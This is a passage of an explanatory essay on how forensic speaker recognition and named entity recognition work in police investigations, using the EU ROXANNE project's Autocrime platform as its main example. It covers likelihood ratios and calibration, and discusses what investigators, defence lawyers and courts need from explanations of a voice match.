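# Explaining how forensic tools recognise speakers and named entities

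## What does a forensic tool do when it recognises a voice or a name?

Speaker recognition software compares voices to assess whether the same person is speaking. Named entity recognition software marks the words in a text that refer to people, places, times or other chosen categories. Police forces and forensic laboratories use both on recorded speech, much of it from lawfully intercepted telephone calls. Speech-to-text software transcribes the recording before named entities are marked.

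An investigator can use a voice match as a lead, to decide which call to listen to first or which person to look at more closely. A court can receive a match as evidence about who was speaking. The same software may be used for both purposes, but a match used as evidence needs a defensible statement of its strength, whereas a lead only has to be worth following.

Autocrime, a platform developed in the European Union's ROXANNE project, covers the whole chain from recording to result. According to INTERPOL's *ROXANNE Project*, the project began in September 2019, ran for 40 months and involved 25 partners, including ten law enforcement agencies. CORDIS, the EU's public record of research projects, gives the aim as automating time-consuming tasks and supporting police decisions, not replacing people. Madikeri, Motlicek and colleagues (2025) report in *Autocrime* that, according to the agencies,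 50% to 80% of the workload in a case goes into extracting preliminary information from raw material such as wiretap audio.

### One call through the platform

In an invented example, a man rings a woman whose number the police have tapped and says, in English, "Tell Pavel to be in Brno at nine." Autocrime receives the audio file and a table with the two telephone numbers, their owners' names if the police know them, and the time of the call. The numbers are not enough to identify who is speaking. The project tested its software on ROXSD, a collection of role-played calls. In the first version, one speaker could use up to three telephones, and as many as five speakers could share one telephone (Maly, Backfried and colleagues, *ROXSD*, 2021).

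**Speech detection.** The software converts the recording to a standard telephone format and marks the stretches that contain speech, discarding ringing, silence and street noise. On the ROXSD calls, this step had an error rate of 1.2%, compared with 4.1% for a common alternative. The investigator doesn't see this step, and if the detector wrongly classifies a muttered sentence as noise, no later step will process it.

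**Separation of speakers.** Many interception systems record each side of a call on its own channel, which keeps the two voices separate. When both sides share one channel, the software cuts the speech into pieces and groups them by voice, a process called diarization. On the test calls, false alarms, missed speech and speech credited to the wrong person added up to 14.8%. The screen shows the conversation labelled by speaker, but not where the software made the cuts or how close each decision was. If the software assigns a piece of one person's speech to the other, that piece becomes part of the other person's voice sample.

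**Speaker embedding.** A neural network now turns each speaker's speech into a fixed-length list of numbers, the speaker embedding. Madikeri and colleagues use a type of network known as a ResNet. *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System* (Weber, Enzinger and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory system of the same family in more detail. The software moves a 25-millisecond window along the speech in 10-millisecond steps and measures the energy in 40 frequency bands at each step. The network condenses these measurements into 512 numbers. It learned to do so by training on about a million recordings of some 6,000 people to identify which of them was speaking. The training shaped the 512 numbers to help with that task, and nobody decided what any single number should stand for. An engineer therefore cannot point to the entry for a deep voice or a Czech accent,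 which causes most of the difficulty in explaining a voice match.

ROXANNE's material calls a stored embedding a "voiceprint". The word is unfortunate because it recalls "voiceprinting", an older practice in which examiners matched pictures of sound by eye. OSAC's *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024), a proposed standard from a US forensic science body, describes voiceprinting as discredited.

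**Comparison and clustering.** A statistical model compares two embeddings and produces a raw score for how similar the two voices are. The score takes into account how much one person's embeddings usually vary from call to call and how much different people's embeddings differ. If the police have already enrolled known speakers by storing a voice sample under each name, the software can compare the speaker on the call with each of them. Otherwise, it sorts the calls into clusters, one for each presumed speaker. It starts with every recording on its own and keeps joining the most similar ones until no remaining pair's score reaches a threshold, which the user can adjust. A stricter threshold produces more presumed speakers with fewer calls each.

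Officers can also change how the software groups recordings. If they know that two telephone numbers belong to different people, they can enter a very low similarity for those recordings to keep them apart. They can also enter a very high value to force recordings together, or merge clusters by hand afterwards. This is sensible because it lets people correct the software's mistakes, but it also means that a "speaker" on the screen may be based on the sound of a voice, an officer's prior belief, or both.

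The platform transcribes speech in seven languages. On the test calls, the transcripts had a word error rate of 28.4% in English and 35.9% in German. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words compared with a human transcript. The software compares several candidate sentences and shows one. Investigators can supply names or code words in advance to make the software more likely to choose a sentence that contains them.

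A second neural network performs named entity recognition. In the invented call, it should mark "Pavel" as a person, "Brno" as a location and "nine" as a time. It works only in English and German, and its accuracy falls by about half when the transcript comes from software rather than a person. Another step decides whether Pavel is one of the two callers or someone else. The investigator sees coloured words in the transcript but no explanation of why each one was coloured.

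Finally, the platform draws a **network graph** of the case. Each presumed speaker is a point, called a node, and the lines between nodes represent calls. People the callers only mention get nodes of a different shape. The speaker network for ROXSD has 127 nodes and 578 lines. Other programs rank the nodes by influence and look for subgroups.

*TRACY Canvas* (Sanchez Lara, Motlicek and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer display for these results. Clicking a node shows an identifier, the gender, the associated speaker, an influence score and a mark for unusual behaviour. Clicking a line shows the call's date, language and topic, the transcript with its marked names, and a button to play the audio. The paper does not list a voice-match score among these details, so the investigator learns that the software has put two calls under one speaker, but not whether the voices cleared the threshold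 easily or narrowly. The influence score could mislead on this point, because it is based on the pattern of calls and not on how well the voices matched. The playback button is the most useful check available, because it lets an officer listen to both calls.

Mistakes can also spread through the graph. In an example in *Graph2Speak* (2020), an earlier paper on identifying speakers in criminal networks, mistaking one speaker for another adds three wrong lines and changes the shape of the whole network. Slides by Kalogiros, Madikeri and Alexopoulos (2022), in *The ROXANNE platform for supporting Law Enforcement practitioners in criminal investigations*, show that the platform compares each new call with a store of known voices, then adds the result to the store. A false match could therefore affect later comparisons.

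### From a score to a likelihood ratio

What a score means depends on the system and the quality of the recording. A value of 14 may be high in one system and ordinary in another, or high for clean recordings and ordinary for noisy ones. Applying a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, which is enough to draw a graph but no longer shows whether the score passed narrowly or by a wide margin.

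Forensic voice comparison compares a questioned recording with a known speaker's recording to assess the strength of evidence about identity. It expresses that strength as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the findings are if the speakers are the same than if they are different. Suppose a laboratory has many pairs of recordings of known origin, made under conditions like those of the case. It draws one curve for the scores of same-speaker pairs and another for the scores of different-speaker pairs. It then compares the questioned recording with a recording of a suspect. At the resulting score, the same-speaker curve has a height, or density, of 0.60 and the different-speaker curve has one of 0.006, so the likelihood ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.006, or 100.

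This does not make it 99% certain that the suspect made the call, although a listener without training may well hear it that way. To get a probability of identity one also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds that the suspect was the caller before anyone compared the voices. The rule is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the suspect and a thousand other people were equally likely to have made the call, the prior odds that the suspect made it are 1 to 1,000. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 100 gives posterior odds of 1 to 10, a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

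The result seems less strange if we count how many people would get a similar score. The true caller has a probability of about 0.06 of scoring within a band 0.1 wide around the observed score, and any one other person has a probability of about 0.0006. But there are a thousand other people, so on average 0.6 of them would score within the band, ten times the figure for the true caller. The match has raised the suspect's odds of being the caller a hundredfold, but he is still unlikely to be the caller.

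If location data had already narrowed the field so that the prior odds were 1 to 10, the same score, with its likelihood ratio of 100, would give posterior odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. Because the prior odds depend on evidence other than the voices, the speech expert reports the likelihood ratio and leaves the prior odds to whoever weighs the rest of the case.

Experts can make this mistake too. OSAC borrows a textbook example in which 80% and 10% give a likelihood ratio of 8, but it describes the 80% as the share of very similar pairs that came from one speaker. The calculation needs the share of same-speaker pairs that are very similar. The share OSAC describes depends on how many same-speaker pairs were in the pile to begin with, which the likelihood ratio is meant to exclude.

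Calibration uses recordings of known origin to convert scores into likelihood ratios that accurately reflect the strength of the evidence. In the system that Weber and colleagues tested, the comparison model formally outputs a likelihood ratio, but they treat it as an uncalibrated score because the model has to estimate so many quantities from limited data. A second, much simpler model (logistic regression) then shifts and scales the scores to fit pairs of known origin, with an adjustment that guards against overstating the evidence in either direction. The recordings used for calibration should match the case. One of their cases involved women speaking Australian English in questioned recordings of several lengths, so they tested the system on recordings of such speakers at a range of lengths, with audio compression like that of the case. Madikeri and colleagues describe a threshold for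 Autocrime but no calibration of this kind. That may be good enough for sorting hundreds of calls, but Autocrime's scores are not likelihood ratios and should not be presented as such.

### Measuring a system

Any threshold lets some different-speaker pairs pass (false matches) and makes some same-speaker pairs fail (missed matches). Raising it reduces false matches but increases missed matches. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error occur at the same rate. At an equal error rate of 5%, one in twenty different-speaker pairs passes and one in twenty same-speaker pairs fails. The equal error rate is convenient for comparing systems, but it depends only on how well the scores separate the two groups. A system that multiplied all its likelihood ratios by 1,000 would have the same equal error rate but greatly overstate the evidence.

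Cllr, short for log likelihood ratio cost, catches that fault. It measures how good a system's likelihood ratios are, on pairs whose true origin the tester knows. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, give the formula, which in words and symbols is:

Cllr = ½ × [ mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs ]

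LR is the likelihood ratio that the system gave to a pair. Each pair contributes a penalty. If the system gives an LR of 100, the penalty is log₂(1.01), about 0.01, when the speakers are the same, and log₂(101), about 6.7, when they are different. An LR of 2 for different speakers is a milder mistake, with a penalty of about 1.6. A system that always gives an LR of 1 provides the court with no information. Its penalty is log₂(2) = 1 on every pair, so its Cllr is 1. A perfect system has a Cllr of 0, and a system with a Cllr above 1 performs worse than one that always gives an LR of 1.

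The total splits into a part for poor separation of the two groups and a part for poor calibration, which helps a laboratory find the source of a problem. A good value is harder to define. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated systems across forensic science and found values for speaker recognition from 0.0002 to 0.98. They suspect that the choice of test recordings may matter more than the choice of method.

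### What Autocrime's results can and cannot say

Autocrime's published speaker results come from ROXSD, a set of staged phone calls. The police agencies in the project could not hand over real intercepts, so the Czech police's National Drug Headquarters drafted a screenplay about drug dealing and volunteers from the partner organisations played the parts. *ROXSD* (Motlicek, Dikici and colleagues, 2024) describes the final collection of 432 calls with 104 speakers, partly recorded with real interception equipment. The organisers deliberately included background noise, changes of language and phones that change hands mid-call.

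| Task | What the software has to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set identification | Pick the speaker from a list that is sure to contain the right one | 95% |
| Open-set identification | Pick one of 13 enrolled speakers, or answer "unknown" | 93% |
| Clustering | Group the recordings by speaker without names | 92% |

These figures are from Madikeri and colleagues. A year earlier, Motlicek and colleagues had reported 96.9% for the closed set and 89.7% for the open set, so the results differ by a few points between versions of the work. They are respectable for calls of this kind. The open-set task more closely resembles an investigation, because a tapped telephone picks up many people unknown to the police.

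The 93% is the share of recordings the software classifies correctly, which can differ widely from the chance that a given match is right. Suppose the software is tested on 1,000 recordings, 100 of them from enrolled speakers, and gets 70 wrong, for an accuracy of 93%. If all 70 errors are strangers wrongly matched to enrolled speakers, it reports 170 matches, of which 41% are false. If all 70 are enrolled speakers it fails to recognise, it reports 30 matches, all correct. The paper gives accuracies for speaker recognition but no equal error rate, Cllr or split between false and missed matches, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to its results.

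The clustering figure also needs careful reading. The software found 88 clusters for 96 speakers, so at least eight people had no cluster of their own and their calls were grouped with someone else's. The testers also matched clusters to the true speakers in whatever way gave the highest accuracy. That is a fair way to score a test, but investigators in a live case have no list of who spoke on each call to match against.

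Test conditions may also differ from those of the next case. *From understanding to justifying*, a paper on AI-based forensic evidence, lists what can vary from one pair of recordings to another: the microphone or telephone line, noise, echo, the language, how loudly someone speaks, and the speaker's health. An average over 104 role-players is a poor guide to how a system will perform on a whispered call on a bad line. A laboratory therefore needs to validate the system by testing it on recordings of known origin under conditions like those of the case.

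### A lead or a piece of evidence

A node in Autocrime's graph is what OSAC calls a binary decision between "same person" and "different people", and it cannot show how strong the grounds for that decision are. This can be adequate for a lead, because an officer can play the calls, check the dates and drop the idea if it fails. In the ROXSD story, three drug cases look separate when the police have only telephone numbers, but voice matching reveals one man at the centre of all three. Maly and colleagues caution that this scenario was for research only, because the law at the time of writing did not allow police to compare voices across cases in this way.

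Leads can also cause harm. In the same story, the police tap the telephones of a suspect's contacts once earlier calls have linked them to him. A false match could lead the police to tap a stranger's telephone long before any court examined the voice comparison.

The work has to be done again in another form before it can be used as evidence. OSAC describes the usual practice, in which a trained practitioner checks that the recordings are long and clean enough, cuts out other voices, chooses suitable comparison recordings and only then runs the software. The outcome is an opinion on how probable the findings are under each of the two hypotheses, which a court can weigh with the other evidence. Descriptions of ROXANNE somewhat blur the distinction between evidence and intelligence. CORDIS says the platform extracts "evidence and actionable intelligence", but the graph produces actionable intelligence,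 not evidence.

### Kinds of explanation

In an undated slide titled *Key ethical issues dealt with*, the ROXANNE project acknowledges that results nobody can understand could harm an investigation or the account of it in court. It promises algorithms that end-users can understand, which could mean several things.

An explanation of the system covers how it works in general, including the chain of steps above, the recordings used to train it, its error rates and its threshold, while an explanation of a single result covers why the software attributed a particular call to a particular speaker. A defendant may have a full explanation of the system and still not know why it produced the result in their case. A likelihood ratio does not explain the result either, because it gives the weight of the match but does not identify which features of the two voices produced it.

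Explanations of a single result also differ in where they come from. A built-in explanation comes directly from the steps by which a model designed to be readable reaches its result. If a system compared average pitch, speaking rate and a few vowel sounds, and added up a score for each, those scores would be the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate analysis of a model that was not designed to be readable. An analyst might blank out parts of the man's speech one at a time and note which omissions lower the score most. For the word "Brno", the analyst could swap neighbouring words and see whether the location mark disappears.

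An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model's result depended on. A built-in explanation should be faithful because it shows the steps of the calculation, though a label such as "speaking rate" can still suggest more than the model measures. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second piece of software that describes how the first reached its result. It can be clear and plausible but wrong, and the officer reading it cannot tell from the explanation alone.

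## Who asks how a match was made, and what do they want to know?

Several people may want to know how the software reached a match, starting with the officer at the screen. Suppose the software attributes the man's side of the call about Pavel and Brno to a suspect whose voice the police have on file. The officer must decide whether to pursue him. If the case goes to court, a forensic practitioner, the lawyers, a judge or jury and the suspect may all ask about the same match, months apart and for different reasons.

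| Who asks | The question | Information that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Is this lead worth following? | How narrowly the match passed the threshold, which calls to replay, any warning about poor sound |
| Forensic practitioner | Is the result reasonable for these recordings? | Amount and quality of speech, differences between the recordings, test results under similar conditions |
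| Defence lawyer | What could have gone wrong? | Settings, manual changes, error rates, who else scored highly |
| Judge or juror | What weight does the match bear? | The likelihood ratio in plain words, and how well the system performs in tests |
| Person identified | Why did the software pick me? | Reasons specific to this match, and a way to challenge it |

In *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (2020), Phillips and Przybocki of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sort users by how quickly they must respond and how much detail they need. In their scheme, an officer responding to a crime in progress needs only minimal support for a match before bringing someone in for questioning, while a detective justifying an arrest needs more. A jury needs to hear, in lay terms, how the system performs in similar and dissimilar situations, and a convict preparing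 an appeal may want the smallest details.

They based this on reasoning about roles and did not ask users. It is plausible, but it gives the least explanation to the person who acts fastest, and a fuller account at the arrest stage comes too late for someone the police have already questioned by mistake. Their voice example suggests that needs also depend on the outcome. A customer wants no explanation when his bank recognises his voice over the telephone, but he wants a detailed one at once if the system refuses him.

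### What investigators ask for

The most detailed evidence on investigators comes from Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*. They interviewed twelve investigators at one UK agency about software that would flag criminal activity in incoming material. The investigators came from three teams that dealt with the same type of crime. The agency did not allow recordings, so the remarks in the paper come from notes taken by a second interviewer.

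Two researchers separately extracted from the notes each thing the software should do or be. After removing duplicates and anything outside the project's scope, they had 827 requirements. Their agreement was moderate for the first three interviews and better for the rest, with values between 0.42 and 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The total indicates how thorough the exercise was, but doesn't measure how much investigators care about explanations. The paper leaves out the requirements about the tool's functions because they are confidential, and it does not break the total down by subject.

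Several investigators wanted the tool to provide a report justifying its output. One wanted enough context to understand each decision fully, while another would have accepted a short statement of the findings with a few key elements to review. One thought a confidence score beside the report might increase trust and wanted the tool to flag uncertain results. The investigators also expected to keep checking the output themselves, and some offered to explain their corrections so that the tool could learn from them.

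A voice-matching tool could meet two of these requests fairly easily. Its report could list the calls it had grouped, the seconds of speech in each and the passages to replay. For the "unsure" signal, Phillips and Przybocki suggest a range of scores in which speaker recognition software gives no decision. They would use it when the sound is poor, there are too few samples, or the speaker is yelling, crying or laughing.

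The confidence score is harder to provide. Nowack and colleagues describe it as the likelihood that the output is correct, which for a voice match depends on the prior odds as well as the voices. Software that displayed "91% confident" would have to rely on an assumption about how many other people could have made the call, and the officer would probably not know what that assumption was.

A safer display would show test results. It might show the officer that, on similar calls, 60 of every 100 same-speaker pairs scored at least this high, and so did 1 of every 100 different-speaker pairs. An officer who had searched 500 strangers' voices could then work out that about five would score this high. This is less convenient than a single percentage, but it would help the officer decide whether to spend a week on the lead.

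### Useful reasons and understandable ones

A Dutch study seems at first to contradict the British one. In *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024) studied police employees who used a text classifier, software that sorts texts into categories. These users considered an explanation's usefulness and usability very important, and its interpretability and understandability less so.

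Both findings can be true because wanting a justification is different from wanting to understand the model. The British investigator who asked for "a few key elements" to review wanted help with the next step. A button that replayed the two stretches of speech that most raised a match score would give that help, even to someone who had never heard of a speaker embedding. The situations also differed, since the British investigators were describing a tool still to be built and the Dutch employees already had one. People may well ask for full reasons when deciding whether to trust a future system, then care more about speed and convenience once they have a queue of cases.

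Two of the British interviews suggest a similar preference. When the interviewers asked which quality mattered most, the notes from both recorded ease of use. A list of requirements does not show which matter most, and people who value understandability less may still want it. Nowack and colleagues cite the Dutch study as finding that understandability and explainability are important, which is hard to reconcile with the study's abstract, where understandability ranks lower.

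Users' preferences are still a poor test of an explanation. The replay button would be just as convenient if it picked the wrong two stretches of speech, and an officer could not detect the mistake by using it. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, compared written, visual and combined explanations with no explanation. One participant wrote that plain language had helped them decide to follow the AI's advice, while another found the visual version overwhelming. The researchers found no major differences between the groups in measures of appropriate trust.

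### What the ROXANNE project asked the police

The ROXANNE project consulted more widely. Kalogiros and colleagues report that its survey of police requirements drew 121 responses from 40 countries, and that the main complaint was the amount of data to process. Madikeri and colleagues also list the price of existing tools, how those tools cope with larger cases, suspects who use several telephone numbers, and criminals who use odd terms for what they are doing. Some agencies also objected to closed-source software because they could not use a product without first checking its source code.

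This last complaint is about transparency, but an agency's engineers would be better placed than its investigators to act on it. The engineers could read the code to check where the software sends recordings, how it applies the threshold and what happens when an officer merges two clusters. They could not learn from the code why the software matched two particular voices, because the code sets out the neural network's structure, while most of what the network learned is in millions of numbers adjusted during training.

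ROXANNE responded by releasing Autocrime under an open-source licence. Madikeri and colleagues offer it free to active police agencies and to recognised security researchers in the EU, but do not mention defence experts.

The public record does not show how many agencies raised the complaint, or whether any asked for explanations of individual matches. The full survey is in a confidential document on end-user requirements, which only the European Commission can release. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists an analysis of police requirements, an analysis of ethical concerns and three field tests, but gives no findings about explanations.

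The ROXANNE project's public ethics slide mentions both investigations and court among its reasons for making results understandable. The slide also warns that police could lose critical thinking and intuition through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The project responded with a tool in which officers can show that they considered the legal, ethical and social issues before making a decision. Such a record could matter a good deal to a court reviewing an officer's conduct, but it would not explain why the software matched the voices.

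In October 2022, ROXANNE let 59 people try Autocrime in person and 67 try it remotely. They included police, researchers, policy makers, and people from industry and civil society. According to Madikeri and colleagues, some asked for location data and more languages, and others praised the platform for combining several technologies and saving manual work. The paper's abstract adds that police found the platform "easy to understand". Users could find it easy to understand and still not know why it had linked two calls, and the paper reports no test of whether they could explain such a link.

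A smaller survey by the project is more useful for designing explanations. Only about 10% of its 31 respondents, who came from eight European countries, had received some training in all four of the project's key technologies. The sample is small, but many officers would probably not understand an explanation that assumes they know what an embedding is. ROXANNE offered courses on speaker identification, named entity recognition and the other parts of the platform, which may help these officers more than anything added to the screen.

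### Checking the result against the recordings

A forensic practitioner preparing evidence has to judge whether the software should have compared the recordings. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026), a paper about a system meant to explain its speaker comparisons, summarises what European forensic guidelines tell practitioners to consider, including the net duration of speech, the technical quality, any mismatch in recording conditions, the relevant population, validation and calibration.

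In the invented case, a five-minute call might contain only twenty seconds of the man talking after the software removes silence and the woman's speech. The police may have recorded his known voice in Czech in a quiet interview room, while on the call he speaks English from a moving car. The relevant population is the other people who could have made the call, perhaps men with a similar accent.

Average performance figures can hide large differences between speakers and between samples, so *CoLMbo-SV* argues for explanations specific to each comparison. These would tell the practitioner which features of the speech were informative, which were unreliable and which the embedding-based decision left out. The paper also requires any number in the explanation to match a measurement. If the report gives the man's average pitch as 118 hertz, a second practitioner should be able to measure about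 the same value from the recording.

A practitioner needs much more detail than an investigator. A warning of "poor recording, match uncertain" may be enough for an investigator to set a lead aside, but the practitioner has to know whether the problem was noise, too little speech or a change of language. More speech from the same telephone might fix a shortage of speech without helping with noise or a change of language.

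### The defence and the person identified

Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in the US public defence community, including defenders and colleagues with legal or technical expertise. The study covers forensic software such as face recognition, gunshot detection and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. It does not list speaker recognition, but much of what the interviewees wanted to know would apply to it.

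They wanted to examine how developers had built and tested the software and how the police or laboratory had used it, but they often could not get that information. With DNA software, an analyst estimates how many people contributed to a sample and chooses the two hypotheses to compare before the program calculates anything, so the defence may need to question those choices as well as the result. It may also need to question the manual changes that Autocrime allows. An explanation that highlighted the most influential moments in the audio could describe the voice comparison accurately without showing that an officer had linked the calls manually, so a log of manual changes may be more useful to the defence.

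Even a good explanation helps only if someone has the time and skill to read it. Jin and Salehi cite a report that, until recently, defenders in New Orleans had caseloads that left seven minutes per client. Their interviewees relied heavily on outside experts but struggled to find or pay for them. Several also described prosecutors and software companies withdrawing the evidence after a judge allowed the defence to examine the tool rigorously.

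When police use a match only as a lead, the defence lawyer may be unable to question it because nobody has mentioned it. Many US police departments formally treat a possible face match as a lead and not as grounds for arrest. If police treat a voice match the same way, the prosecution may present only the evidence that police found afterwards.

The views of the people whom the software identifies are largely missing. Jin and Salehi warn against treating public defenders' views as a substitute for those of their clients, and leave the clients' needs to future work. Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, at least consider the question. They work in the Innovation Lab of Europol, the EU's agency for police cooperation, and imagine a remote biometric system that prompts officers to stop people and check their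 identity. They consider four outcomes:

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person not wanted | No check, no benefit from an explanation | Identity check, high benefit |
| Person wanted | Identity check, low benefit | No check, no benefit |

They conclude that an explanation is most valuable to someone the system has wrongly flagged, and that more accurate systems reduce the need for explanations. This makes sense for a stop in the street, where the person knows they have been stopped and can ask why. It applies less well to intercepted calls, because someone whose phone the police tap after a false voice match may not find out for a long time, if ever. Until then, the person with the most to gain from an explanation cannot ask for one. A correctly identified speaker may also have good reason to question how much weight the match deserves.

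The police also don't know which cell of the table applies when the match appears, so the practical answer is to save an explanation with every match, whether or not anyone asks for it. Phillips and Przybocki similarly recommend that a system generate its explanation when it makes the decision, even if people read it only later.

### What a court needs to weigh

A judge or juror has to decide how much the match adds to the rest of the case. PROBabLE Futures, a UK research project on AI in criminal justice, held a discussion in Newcastle on 8 June 2026 to test its plans for two mock trials. The participants came from policing, the AI industry, law, psychology and linguistics. According to the project, several of them thought a tool's credibility would depend less on its technical sophistication than on whether lay people could understand what it did and how far to trust it.

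They seemed more comfortable with automatic transcription than with software that recognises an object from a witness's description, because anyone can check a transcript against the recording. With a voice match, jurors can listen to both recordings, but they cannot judge from how alike the voices sound whether the likelihood ratio is 10 or 10,000.

The participants also feared that arguments about the AI could distract a jury from a thin investigation. They wanted police forces to have their policies and test records ready before a trial, and noted that the person who operates a tool may be unable to explain how it works. The concern about juries is based on what experts expect. The mock trials should provide better evidence, but they do not begin until the end of 2026.

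### Europol's case for explaining anyway

Zocholl and colleagues at Europol do not think one explanation can serve everyone. A police officer and a person affected by a decision may ask about the same output, but they have different background knowledge and may need different information, presented differently. The researchers list eleven qualities of a good explanation: simple, contrastive, selective, explicit, deterministic, social, meaningful, accurate, causal, timely and actionable.

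A contrastive explanation shows what distinguishes one result from another. It might compare a call that was added to a suspect's cluster with one that narrowly missed being added. A deterministic explanation is the same each time it is generated, and a social one suits the recipient's expertise and language. An actionable explanation helps the reader decide whether to accept the output.

The list is sensible, but no single page could satisfy all of it, because "selective" means including only what the reader needs for one purpose, while "explicit" means including all the relevant information. A two-line note can be enough for an officer but useless to a defence expert. It would be better to keep one full record of each match and draw from it a short explanation for the officer, a technical one for the practitioner and a plain one for the court.

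Zocholl and colleagues warn that a fluent sentence or an impressive picture can persuade someone to accept a wrong result, and that people more readily accept explanations that confirm what they already believe. Citing the Dutch study, they report that users who misread an explanation may make a decision that contradicts both the software's output and the explanation. They also concede that no known method guarantees a full account of how a model works.

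They nevertheless argue that doing without explanations is riskier. AI outputs already influence police decisions, even when a human formally makes them, and more of those outputs will go unexplained if explanation methods lag behind. Explanations can also expose a model that has learned the wrong thing. Their example is a deepfake detector that relies on an image's size and format because the fakes in its training data happened to differ in these ways. A speaker recognition system might similarly give two calls a high score partly because they came over the same telephone line.

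That is a good argument for giving explanations to developers and auditors, who can examine many results and repair the model, but a weaker one for giving them to an officer in the middle of a case. The authors compare explained outputs with unexplained ones, but a police force could also use a well-tested system without explanations and require officers to listen to the recordings before acting. They offer no trial comparing these options.

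Their practical advice, much of it from the Dutch study, is to use simple natural language with few words and numbers, show only one numerical measure, and test whether the intended readers interpret it correctly. They also suggest making users think by giving them separate pieces of an explanation to put together. This could reduce careless acceptance, but it would take time, and the investigators who most wanted an easy-to-use tool might dislike it.

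### How few studies concern voice

Newer research with police users has mostly looked at other technologies. Brännström, García Laredo and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Mixed Reality in Police Interventions*, worked with 20 police officers in Catalonia and 19 in Sweden on headsets that overlay information on what an officer sees. The researchers thought it was not enough simply to ask people about unfamiliar technology, so they taught the officers about trustworthy AI and let them use the headsets before asking what they wanted. A study of voice matching could similarly let investigators work through some true and false matches before asking what they want the screen to show. Swofford and Champod have interviewed laboratory managers, lawyers and judges in the United States, but about algorithms in forensic science generally.

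The *Briefing note on the ethical issues* (2025), from the UK government's advisory Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, covers voice recognition, including its possible use by police for surveillance. The group gathered evidence from the public sector, academia and civil society on technical, ethical and legal questions, a broader exercise than testing what users need from an explanation of a match.

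The main interview studies therefore apply to voice only by analogy. Nowack and colleagues could not disclose what kind of data their investigators handled, and Jin and Salehi centred their interviews on faces and DNA. The Dutch study is closer to named entity recognition, because its participants used software that works on text. Utrecht University's *Responsible and transparent AI* describes related research with the Dutch police that explains a classifier's result by picking out words or sentences from the text. An officer can read those words and judge whether they support the result, but has no equally simple way to inspect the 512 numbers of a speaker embedding.

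## Can a speaker recognition system be built to show its reasons?

The numbers in a speaker embedding have no set meaning, so a system with a built-in explanation must compare voices using quantities that people can name or at least examine one at a time. This idea predates today's neural networks. *The case for automatic higher-level features in forensic speaker recognition* criticised the standard systems of its day for relying on cepstral features, which are compact descriptions of the sound spectrum that are hard to interpret. It described "higher-level" features, which include habits of pronunciation and rhythm, as more promising.

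Recent designs keep a neural network but make its result pass through something more readable, such as facts about the speaker, a list of voice attributes or the individual sounds of speech.

### Comparing personal attributes

Someone who overheard the man on the invented call might describe him as a Czech in his thirties. Wu, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Attribute-Based Speaker Verification*, built a system that compares voices in similar terms. It takes two recordings and estimates each speaker's gender, age, nationality and profession, using a separate classifier for each attribute. It then calculates how similar the recordings are on each attribute, and a much smaller model turns the four similarities into a score. Researchers call this structure a concept bottleneck because the decision can use only information that passes through the named attributes.

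Wu and colleagues measured similarity in two ways. The simpler measure is 1 if two recordings get the same label and 0 if they don't, so a user might see "same nationality, different age group". The other compares all the probabilities the classifier assigns, so two recordings that both seem 60% Czech and 40% Slovak count as almost identical. Comparing probabilities gave a lower equal error rate, 18% at best against 23% for comparing labels, but a result like "nationality similarity 0.97" is harder to explain than "both Czech".

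The test recordings came from VoxCeleb, a widely used public collection of celebrity clips from YouTube. Two ordinary speaker recognition systems had equal error rates of 3.5% and 1.8% on it. Better classifiers would not close the gap, because even when the researchers supplied every speaker's true attributes, the attribute-based system's error rate fell only to 15%. Too many people share the same gender, nationality, age and profession.

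Casework would be harder still. If the other people who could have made the call are also Czech men in their thirties, two recordings are about as likely to match on gender, nationality and age when they come from different speakers as when they come from the same speaker. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, even if the list of matching attributes looks convincing.

Some of the labels are also unreliable. The classifiers were right about gender 99% of the time, but about nationality only 70% to 75% and about profession 56% to 67%, even though profession was the most useful single attribute. The professions were taken from Wikipedia and include politician, actor and singer. A profession classifier could partly be recognising the places where such people give interviews, and it would be of little use on tapped calls about drugs.

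Parts of the calculation are also unreadable. The best results needed a random forest or a small neural network as the second model. Logistic regression, which has one readable weight per attribute, reached 20%. The most accurate version also estimated the attributes from ordinary speaker embeddings, so a user would learn that the software had labelled both men as Czech, but not why.

A longer list of attributes that describe the voice itself may do better. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Vo-Ve*, represent a voice by the probabilities of explicit voice attributes and report that this performs competitively with conventional embeddings in judging speaker similarity. *SpeakerLLM* (2026) suggests that named attributes are still not enough for everyone. One of the model reports used to train it lists similar gender, age, linguistic background, pitch and brightness of tone, then adds that unnamed "latent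 speaker-identity cues" are similar too.

### Multiplying a likelihood ratio for each attribute

Imen Ben-Amor and Jean-François Bonastre borrowed a different idea from forensic DNA work, where a laboratory compares two samples at several places in the genome, calculates a likelihood ratio for each place and multiplies the ratios. Their method, binary-attribute-based likelihood ratio (BA-LR), does the same with binary attributes of a voice. In *Forensic speaker recognition with BA-LR*, Ben-Amor, Bonastre and van der Vloed (2024) adapted the formula to speech because any voice recording can be incomplete, whereas a suspect's DNA profile is normally complete.

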